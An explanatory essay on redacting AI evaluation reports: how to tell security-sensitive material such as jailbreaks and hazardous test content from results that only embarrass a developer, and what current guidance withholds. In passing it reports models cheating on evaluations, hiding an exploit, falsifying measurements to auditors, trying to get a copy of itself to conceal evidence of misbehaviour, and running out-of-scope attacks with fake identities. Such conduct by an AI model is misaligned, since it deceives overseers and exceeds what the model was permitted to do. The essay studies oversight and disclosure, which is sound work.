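# Telling security-sensitive detail from damaging results in AI evaluation findings

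## What does an AI evaluation report contain, and why would anyone withhold part of it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or of the company that builds it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many of these tests themselves. They also let outsiders run tests, often in the last days before a model goes on sale, and the outsiders write up what they find. Someone then decides how much of the write-up the public may read. In October 2026, AI companies and their testers were still negotiating how that decision should be made, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

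The developer is the company that builds the model under test. The evaluator is an outside person or organization that tests the developer's models or examines its safety claims. The reviewer decides which parts of the evaluator's findings may appear in public, and redaction is the removal of a passage from the public version. The developer is very often also the reviewer. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) disclosed at the top of its report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

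### Who evaluates, and what they measure

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR mostly measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can finish unaided. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Consulting firms have begun to enter the field too. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff.

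Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers use prompts, tools and extra training to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do without being asked, such as lying or cheating. In safeguard tests, testers try to get past the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as its training to refuse certain requests or a filter on its answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testers who wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation or rephrase a forbidden request until it gets through.

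Evaluators can also examine the developer itself, including who signs off a release, how the company monitors its models, and whether it keeps its published promises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this work ultimately matters most, because an assessment can be right about the model it examined and still wrong about the company's overall risk. They also found that outside assessors had given it comparatively little attention.

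### The layers of a report

A full report on any of these goes from the general to the specific. There is no standard for what it must include, but most of what it could include falls into eight layers.

1. The verdict. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.
2. Overall figures. METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time, came to about 11.3 hours.
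3. A description of the method. METR's standard practice is to mark any attempt at cheating as a failure.
4. Prompts and tools. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness, software through which the model can act on a computer.
5. Transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. One such record would show GPT-5.6 Sol hiding an exploit in an interim submission to expose a task's secret tests.
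6. Hazardous test content. In biosecurity, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the questions and answer keys may themselves contain information unfit for wide publication.
7. Confidential facts supplied by the developer. OpenAI told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.
8. Facts about how the testing was run. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, after agreeing on five; a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that 20 or more are often necessary.

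The verdict and the overall figures are summary results, meaning conclusions without the material that produced them. Many public documents contain little else. A system card is the report that a developer issues with a new model. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI classed all three versions as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. The card also describes the supporting work, but NPR found that such documents can give little detail about how testers reached their results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, gives about a sentence of findings per model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it records only that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

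A summary result can mean very little without the details behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the 11.3-hour estimate depends heavily on how those attempts are treated. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, while excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a reviewer had cut the paragraph on cheating but kept the 11.3 hours, the report would have misled nearly every reader, even though the number was correctly reported. Such a cut would be a material redaction, meaning one that changes what a reader can conclude about the risk.

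Many redactions are smaller than that. Replying to a question about an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. These belong to three different layers. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers can't check this for themselves.

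Details withheld from the public can still go to a smaller group of readers. Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the whole report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor attests is fair. A fuller version that goes only to named recipients is called a private annex.

### Three reasons to withhold

Some passages in an evaluation report would help a reader do harm. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It gave an attacker remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI published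 the success rate, but the working attack is a security-sensitive detail, at least while the vulnerabilities remain unfixed. A security-sensitive detail is information that someone could use to cause harm, or to cause it more easily. Published advice for evaluators already singles out such information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, as summarised by UK AISI, favours openness about methods but would hold back hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards.

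Other passages would help a competitor. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential, whether or not it is dangerous. Evaluators can come across trade secrets unintentionally. For example, some tests use log-probabilities, the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a skilled analyst can infer details of the model's size and design from these scores. Developers also worry that an evaluator's staff will take what they learn to a rival.

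A commercial secret may also be evidence about risk. METR was somewhat reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI does not train against the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its intentions. Developers tend to guard such details about training, but this one is close to the centre of METR's argument. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

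Some findings make the developer look bad. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that in tests GPT-5 would submit falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. It is hard to see how an attacker could use this finding. Any harm to OpenAI would be reputational, which here means a loss to the developer that comes only from what readers think of it after learning a finding. Apollo still published the finding, and METR's remarks on cheating passed through OpenAI's review intact. Some unflattering results therefore reach the public, but it is impossible to tell from the published record how many do not.

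People easily conflate these reasons, even in good faith. Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have more access, discuss help to attackers, leaked intellectual property and reputational damage in one paragraph under the heading "Security risks". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, quotes Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details", and "sensitive" could cover any of these three reasons.

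### Who bears which cost

A developer directly bears the commercial and reputational losses from publication. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents in which it allegedly lost control of its models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. If a stranger uses a published detail to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on other people. A developer therefore has some reason to guard its secrets and its image more closely than the public interest requires. Its security objections may still be genuine, since it knows its safeguards best, and the Frontier Model Forum reasonably warns that detailed documentation of protective systems could help someone defeat them.

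Evaluators have mixed incentives. An embarrassing finding does not in itself harm them and may build their reputation, but they need the developer to give them access again. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, together with free use of AI companies' products, gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR more bluntly that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators also have a reason of their own for secrecy, which fits none of the three above. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test worthless.

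The public, including customers, insurers, regulators and anyone whom a model might hurt, loses out if dangerous instructions get out or if a danger stays hidden. Members of the public gain very little from a developer's good reputation in itself, and a finding that damages it may be the one they most need when deciding whether to trust the product. As Brundage and colleagues observe, outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative result.

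### When the testing happens behind closed doors

Outsiders have some protection against a self-serving redaction once a model is on sale. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that independent evaluators of a released model may publish without its approval, but that results from testing before release require its consent. Anyone who doubts a result on a released model can also buy access and repeat the test, though the repeat may not be exact, because models give varying answers and developers keep updating them.

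Neither check is possible in a closed environment, where the test runs on the developer's premises or systems and uses material that never leaves them. Such arrangements are becoming more common. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, whose access is already in dispute. Staff of the research lab Transluce are to spend six weeks on site, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and six people from Apollo are to spend four months there. Depending on the assignment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and models that nobody outside OpenAI has used.

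A reviewer must approve everything the evaluators want to publish. Outsiders can't rerun the test because they don't have the model or the data. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that exact replication may be infeasible where a technique would reveal sensitive information or depends on company secrets. If the reviewer removes a passage and cites security, readers can see that something is missing but can't check whether the stated reason is true.

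METR understood informally that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says it altered none of them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI has since agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the project.

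## How does publishing a detail raise risk?

A reviewer who cuts a passage on security grounds is claiming that publishing it would make some harm more likely. True information can do harm in several ways, some of which involve no attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued them in *Information Hazards* (2011), and guidance on AI evaluation still uses some of his terms. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

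### Two ways of sorting information hazards

Bostrom sorts the hazards once by the form in which the information travels. Five of his forms matter for an evaluation report.

- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The answer key to a test on dangerous biology would be one.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, which a capable person can work out alone. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible.
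- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known. An attacker has countless options, so a report that singles out the most promising one saves a long search.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. A transcript of a model carrying out an attack from start to finish might serve as one.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. A developer that blacks out only the pages on one safeguard may be showing readers where it is worried.

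Redacting a detail can draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable.

He then sorts the hazards again by effect. In an enemy hazard, an adversary learns something and becomes more dangerous. In an intellectual property hazard, a rival firm gets hold of a company's knowledge and weakens its competitive position. In an embarrassment hazard, someone suffers distress or loses reputation because embarrassing facts come out. These effects match the three reasons for withholding part of an evaluation report: security, trade secrets and reputation. The distinction between danger and embarrassment therefore long predates arguments over AI system cards.

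The form of a passage doesn't determine its effect, though. A single transcript could help an attacker, show a rival how a tool works, and embarrass the developer. Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" covers all of these effects, so a reviewer who cites one has not said who is in danger. Later writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on critical steps of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known.

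Bostrom notes that embarrassment can cost a firm billions of dollars and that fear of it can suppress frank discussion. He cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. A developer could reasonably make the same argument for keeping interviews with its staff out of a public report, but that would be an argument about protecting candour, not about keeping information from attackers.

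### A simple model of attempts and success

Bostrom's catalogue doesn't say how serious each hazard is. A small calculation, with numbers invented purely for illustration, shows what publication could change:

expected successful attacks = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that ten people a year try to use a model to cause serious harm, and that each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.10 a year, or one every ten years. If an evaluator then publishes a working method for bypassing the model's safeguards, and the chance of success rises to 4%, the expected number rises to 0.40 a year even if nobody new tries. If the evaluator publishes only the summary result that testers bypassed the safeguards, the news might draw in two more people, which would raise the expected number to 0.12 a year because each attempt would still have a 1% chance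 of success.

The developer may also repair the safeguard in response to the same news. If the repair halves the chance of success to 0.5%, twelve attempts give a total of 0.06, which is lower than the 0.10 before publication. Reducing the chance of success by just a sixth would be enough to offset the two extra attempts and bring the total back to 0.10. If the full method is published, the chance of success has to fall by three quarters to do the same.

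In this model, publishing a detail mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, while publishing a summary mainly raises the number of attempts. A summary could still do more damage if it attracted enough attackers, but here it would have to quadruple the attempts to do as much damage as publishing the method.

The totals also depend on how long the flaw stays open. Suppose the published method succeeds 4% of the time until the developer repairs the safeguard and 0.5% of the time afterwards. If the repair comes after one month, the year's total is about 0.08, slightly lower than if the evaluator had kept quiet and the developer had done nothing. If it comes after six months, the total is 0.225. The two totals are equal if the repair comes after a little over seven weeks.

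The evaluator can do better by giving the method to the developer alone and publishing only the summary. With twelve attempts and a repair after one month, the total is about 0.065. The repair depends on the developer acting on a private report, and developers sometimes don't. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one such case. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the developer now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model would give guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

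The calculation leaves out how bad a successful attack would be, and an attack that kills thousands should count for more than a defaced website. It also treats all attempts alike. People drawn by a headline may well be less capable than those already trying, in which case 0.12 is too high.

### What attackers already know

Whether 1% would become 4% depends on who the attackers are. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses this for published AI research, and most of its analysis also applies to evaluation reports.

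Publishing a detail mainly helps people who are capable enough to apply it but not to discover it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". It does little for attackers who would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another anyway. It also does little for people who can't understand it or lack the other things they would need to use it.

The width of that zone depends on what the evaluator publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that people with very little expertise may be able to use ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw, whereas a scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it on their own. In an evaluation report, a prompt that works when pasted in is like the ready-made code. If the report describes only the general approach, readers have to build the prompt themselves, and many would fail.

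A reviewer therefore needs to know what is already public, which is quite a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that anyone could look up. Publishing one more could still do harm, because the combinations that worked were not necessarily public. A list of the combinations that work against a particular model would spare an attacker the search, which is Bostrom's attention hazard, and would probably raise the chance of success.

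A related argument for publishing a detail is that someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should give this argument no weight, because everyone can make it at once. They suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

A detail that doesn't help the most capable attackers may still help others. A state intelligence service may learn nothing from an evaluator's report, but Shevlane and Dafoe say that people deciding whether to publish should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, many of whom have far less talent and computing power. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A group that teaches existing techniques seems likely to adopt new ones.

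### When publication helps the defenders

Publication can also help those who defend against an attack. This argument is familiar from computer security, where researchers usually tell the software maker about a flaw, wait for a repair, and then publish. AI researchers borrowed both the practice and the arguments for it. When OpenAI held back its larger GPT-2 language models in 2019, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term. Critics who wanted faster publication also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

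Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the analogy with software holds. Disclosure works well for software because of special conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also relatively easy to find, so attackers may discover them even without disclosure.

Their other examples don't meet some of these conditions. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some viruses are hard to vaccinate against, so research on making them does little to help defenders. Knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone,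 and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They set aside the other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account, so their conclusion is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

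Their paper is about AI research in general, and some evaluation findings are closer to the software case than others. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can change a filter for every user at once, much as a website owner can repair a website. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Google has been less hopeful, saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, the danger from a published jailbreak fades quickly after someone reports it to the developer, but if Google is right, the danger could last for much of the model's life.

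Publishing a flaw may still be risky after one developer has repaired it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar systems, which makes disclosure before a repair more dangerous. They propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the affected companies and set a delay before publication. Models that anyone can download are harder to repair, since a developer can't recall the copies people already have.

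If an evaluator publishes hazardous test content, such as a correct answer to a question about weaponising a pathogen, the developer can train its model never to give that answer, but readers no longer need the model. No software update makes the answer less useful. A reviewer can therefore reasonably set an end date for redacting a jailbreak, but may have to redact such an answer permanently.

Some current secrecy terms don't make this allowance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of an Anthropic programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and forbids them to disclose even resolved ones without express consent. A resolved jailbreak could still work on another company's model, so a short further delay might be justified, but an indefinite ban is hard to justify on security grounds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms help companies' reputations more than public safety.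 Both have a stake in looser terms, because Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. They would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Anthropic already lets researchers publish cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model once they have agreed the timing with the company.

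### What current guidance holds back

Several bodies have advised evaluators on what to publish and what to withhold. The most general advice is in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The post makes maximum transparency the default. It recommends publishing the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainties, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends withholding hazardous datasets, ways around safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data.

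The post also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result without much risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities, because they have to fix them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) has a similar arrangement for biology. Its public tier includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. A second tier, for trusted networks, includes detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold. The private tier contains specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. It goes only to those who need it to prevent harm, such as the developer or a national security agency. The Forum would share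 a vulnerability more widely after a repair or a preset time, such as 12 months. The Forum calls the tiers preliminary, but its list of *Publications* shows no later edition as of September 2026.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 items that a model report should contain about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer may leave out a sensitive item without losing marks if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has received the missing information. That party must then attest to what it saw. This looks feasible, since several developers already share many details with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

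| Material | AAIMES Network | Frontier Model Forum | *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and conclusions | Public, with uncertainty and limits | Public in outline, unless they reveal a specific new threat or an exploitable flaw | Public, with uncertainty and number of runs |
| Sample question | Possibly an artificial one | Public, without the hazardous parts | Public, with major parts redacted if necessary |
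| Full hazardous test set | Vetted recipients who need it | Developers, evaluators and security agencies who need it | Not required |
| Elicitation methods | Public, except what would help an attacker | Trusted networks | Public, with an outside attestation for sensitive parts |
| Ways round safeguards | Developers and trusted public bodies | Developer and others who need to act, until a repair or a time limit | May be left out if a third party receives them |

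The three documents agree fairly closely on the extremes. All of them support publishing the overall result in ordinary cases, and none supports publishing a jailbreak that still works. They differ most on elicitation. Readers need those details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, because a low score after a weak attempt is very little evidence about a model. The Forum reports that many experts wanted elicitation methods in the public tier, but that there was not enough consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires more, including the resource limits and, if possible, example prompts.

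A redacted test question can still be informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a model example in which a question asks for a laboratory protocol. The example omits the pathogen's name and the steps of the answer, but still shows the type of task and roughly how long the missing steps are. It also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty and describes its level of detail as typical of the test. These details let a critic ask whether the test was hard enough while giving an attacker almost no help.

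Several of the Forum's categories depend on an evaluation's result. If the evaluation finds that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some of the Forum's experts want more openness, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This makes sense for security, because the details of a successful test help an attacker more than those of a failed one. But the public may then learn the least about the results that would most embarrass a developer. The Forum also advises against drawing attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. One passage exempts models already available to the public, but another states the rule without that exception.

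None of the three documents lists the developer's reputation as a reason to withhold anything, but they differ on trade secrets. The Canadian post limits its reasons to misuse, safety and the validity of tests. The Frontier Model Forum would keep training data private because of misuse, attention and proprietary concerns together, so a reader who knew only that the data was in the private tier couldn't tell which concern applied. *STREAM (ChemBio)* avoids asking for anything that would expose proprietary methods or "otherwise be inappropriate to share publicly", a phrase that could cover almost any objection. The outside attestation limits the damage because at least one independent party sees what is missing.

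*Best Practice*, the longer technical guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds little on secrecy. It covers automated tests of ability, but not adversarial tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results. It tells evaluators to document any jailbreaks they tried, including the methods and effects, and to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, but it doesn't specify who may read these records. Complete records are useful even if they stay private, because a government institute can't vouch for a redacted passage unless someone has kept the original.

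### Keeping test questions out of training data

Evaluators also withhold harmless questions because a published test loses its value once later models have trained on it, a problem they call contamination.

Contamination damages the measurement without changing either number in the model of attempts and success. A contaminated test of ability can make an AI model look more capable than it is, and a contaminated test of good behaviour can make it look safer. School mathematics questions need protection from contamination as much as virology questions do.

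The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping the questions, the answers or both private to reduce the problem. Some evaluators also put "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text, in published tests to help people detect whether a test has entered a training set. The Canadian post calls such methods insufficient and recommends that evaluators hold back part of every test. A model that does much better on the published part than on the private part was probably trained on the published part. How much to hold back is still disputed, but the post argues that the proportion must be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

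Sometimes the questions must stay secret from the developer too, and the AAIMES Network suggests that impartial third parties should hold them. The risk of contamination justifies withholding test items and close copies of them, but it gives a reviewer no reason to remove a score, a verdict or an account of how the model behaved unless the text reveals the questions.

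## Can a summary result be dangerous, or a detail harmless?

How specific a passage is relates only loosely to how dangerous it is. Some summaries could help an attacker, and many details couldn't, including some that a developer would most like to cut. Reducing the published guidance to "publish summaries and withhold details" would therefore lead reviewers to misjudge some passages. The rule would still be quick to apply and often right, because a score rarely helps an attacker as much as a working jailbreak does.

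### Summaries that could help an attacker

Suppose an evaluator reports that a filter still in use lets through 1% of forbidden requests. If each try is independent, an attacker who sends 300 requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the attacker would need about 30,000 requests for the same chance. The published rate therefore helps an attacker judge whether to persist. However, anyone can roughly estimate a 1% rate by sending a few hundred requests. Publishing the rate saves an attacker the most work when the rate is very low, which is also when the attacker has less reason to persist.

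The British government has published something close to a failure rate. The science and technology ministry's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that every system UK AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, and that the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. An attacker could conclude that a few hours of expert work might be enough to find one.

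News of an unrepaired flaw can also help attackers. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its model Astra had found and used two "zero-day" vulnerabilities during a test, flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that it was still reporting them. The risk from such an announcement depends mostly on how much it narrows an attacker's search. Any large program has undiscovered flaws, so an attacker gains almost nothing from hearing that two more exist somewhere. If the company names the program, attackers know where to look, and if it names the component, they may find the flaw before the maintainers fix it.

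Even a score can be evidence of flaws in real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes a set of tasks in which the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Success on one of these tasks very likely means that the model has found a way into a product people are using.

A statement that a model can help with a weapon contains no method, but it may change the mind of someone who had assumed that chatbots were useless for the purpose. DSIT said, without naming a model, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. OpenAI was more specific, saying that Astra had built a chain of exploits that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Few browsers are in wide use, so even this description narrows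 the possible targets, though probably not by enough to matter.

Rankings save an attacker from testing every model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's scores for named models on expert-level hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. An attacker could use this list to choose a tool, but would still have to get past the top model's safeguards. A ranking of safeguards would be more useful to the attacker, but DSIT said only that protection varies across companies.

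Models that anyone can download are a harder case, because users can often remove the safeguards. UK AISI still published a comparison in which GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, did about as well on hacking tasks as the most capable models released four months earlier. An attacker could see that result as a reason to use GLM-5.2, but a company planning its defences needs the same information.

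A breakdown by topic can be more dangerous to publish than an average, and also less misleading. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of forbidden requests across ten equally tested topics, with 99% blocked in nine of them and 59% in the tenth. Nobody could tell from the average that the filter misses about two in five forbidden requests on one topic. Publishing the breakdown would direct attackers to that topic, but leaving it out would mislead a hospital or regulator concerned with that topic.

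### The mosaic argument

A reviewer may accept that each fact is harmless alone and still object to publishing them together. American national security lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. Just Security, a website on national security law, quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, who explains that items of little use individually "can take on added significance where combined with other items of information".

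Summary results can be more dangerous together than separately. A ranking of models by hacking skill does limited harm by itself, and so does a ranking by strength of safeguards, but anyone with both can pick the most capable of the poorly guarded models. The two rankings may come from different evaluators, neither of whom has published anything very dangerous.

AI agents may also make it easier to piece together separate details. In April 2026, UK AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its own research platform. The institute had taken some precautions, but the agent still worked out whose platform it was on, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the research had taken place. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators who hold jailbreak findings to analyse what readers could infer from the material they share.

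The mosaic argument has no natural limit. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. According to Just Security, the US government has increasingly used it to resist freedom-of-information requests since the September 2001 attacks. Pozen, then a law student, argued in the Yale Law Journal that the theory is inherently especially prone to abuse, as WNYC Studios reported at the time. A scholar of government secrecy later told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for officials to use it to justify withholding material.

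This argument is open to abuse because an official only has to show that a document might become dangerous when combined with other information, and can refuse to identify that information because it is secret too. A developer could say the same about any passage in an evaluation report. The claim becomes much easier to test if the developer has to identify the other information, privately if necessary, and explain what an attacker could do with the combination, which takes one sentence for the two rankings.

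### How much does attention matter?

If a summary contains no method and no clue to one, the security argument against publishing it is that the news could attract attackers. In the earlier calculation of attempts and successes, news of a bypass drew in two extra attackers a year. That number was invented, and there is very little evidence for estimating the real one.

Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, which is some evidence of demand for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the group wants help troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. So dangerous people use these techniques, but neither case shows that an evaluator's warning gave them the idea. They could as easily have got it from social media, where many jailbreakers post their results.

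One more report probably draws little extra attention to a subject that is already in the news. UK AISI published alarming results about two OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. By then an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had kept millions of people from using many of its online benefit services for five days, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Anyone planning an attack that week could already have learned from the news that AI can help with hacking. Attention might matter more in biology, where a warning could point to a method that few people have considered.

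A developer that runs a model on its own servers could supply better evidence by counting how many users attempted a certain kind of misuse in the weeks before and after a publication. An evaluator could reasonably ask for this count before agreeing to cut a summary because of the attention it might attract.

Publicity about a weakness also reaches people who can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's looser terms for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 to outside pressure, because an alleged jailbreak of that kind had led the US government to shut off access to the model days after its launch. If they are right, publicity about one weakness made it easier for outsiders to report the next.

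### Details that only embarrass

Some of the most telling details from UK AISI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra would be useless to an attacker, but a reader who saw only the rate of attacks would miss them. The model was supposed to complete a simulated cybersecurity exercise, and it often asked for permission before attacking something outside the exercise. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

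The model also created fake identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. A transcript of this behaviour would embarrass OpenAI, but most of it would be safe to publish. The likely exception is the malicious code that the model tried to deliver, which a reviewer could remove.

A high rate of cheating is also a damaging result that gives an attacker nothing to use. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model UK AISI tested on cybersecurity had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 12.6% of tests. The institute defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Readers need the rate to interpret the institute's other scores, because a model that cheats its way to an answer hasn't shown the skill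 under test. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for this reason, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in its published results. An account of how a model cheated could be more sensitive if the shortcut relied on a flaw in software that other people use, but the evaluator could describe the cheating and withhold the flaw until someone fixed it.

Testing dates are also details, but an attacker has no use for them. UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month, according to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). Four days was apparently long enough for 12 runs of one very demanding test, but readers may wonder what the institute would have found with a month, and whether OpenAI had time to act on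 the results before the launch.

### Unfavourable results that a public body published

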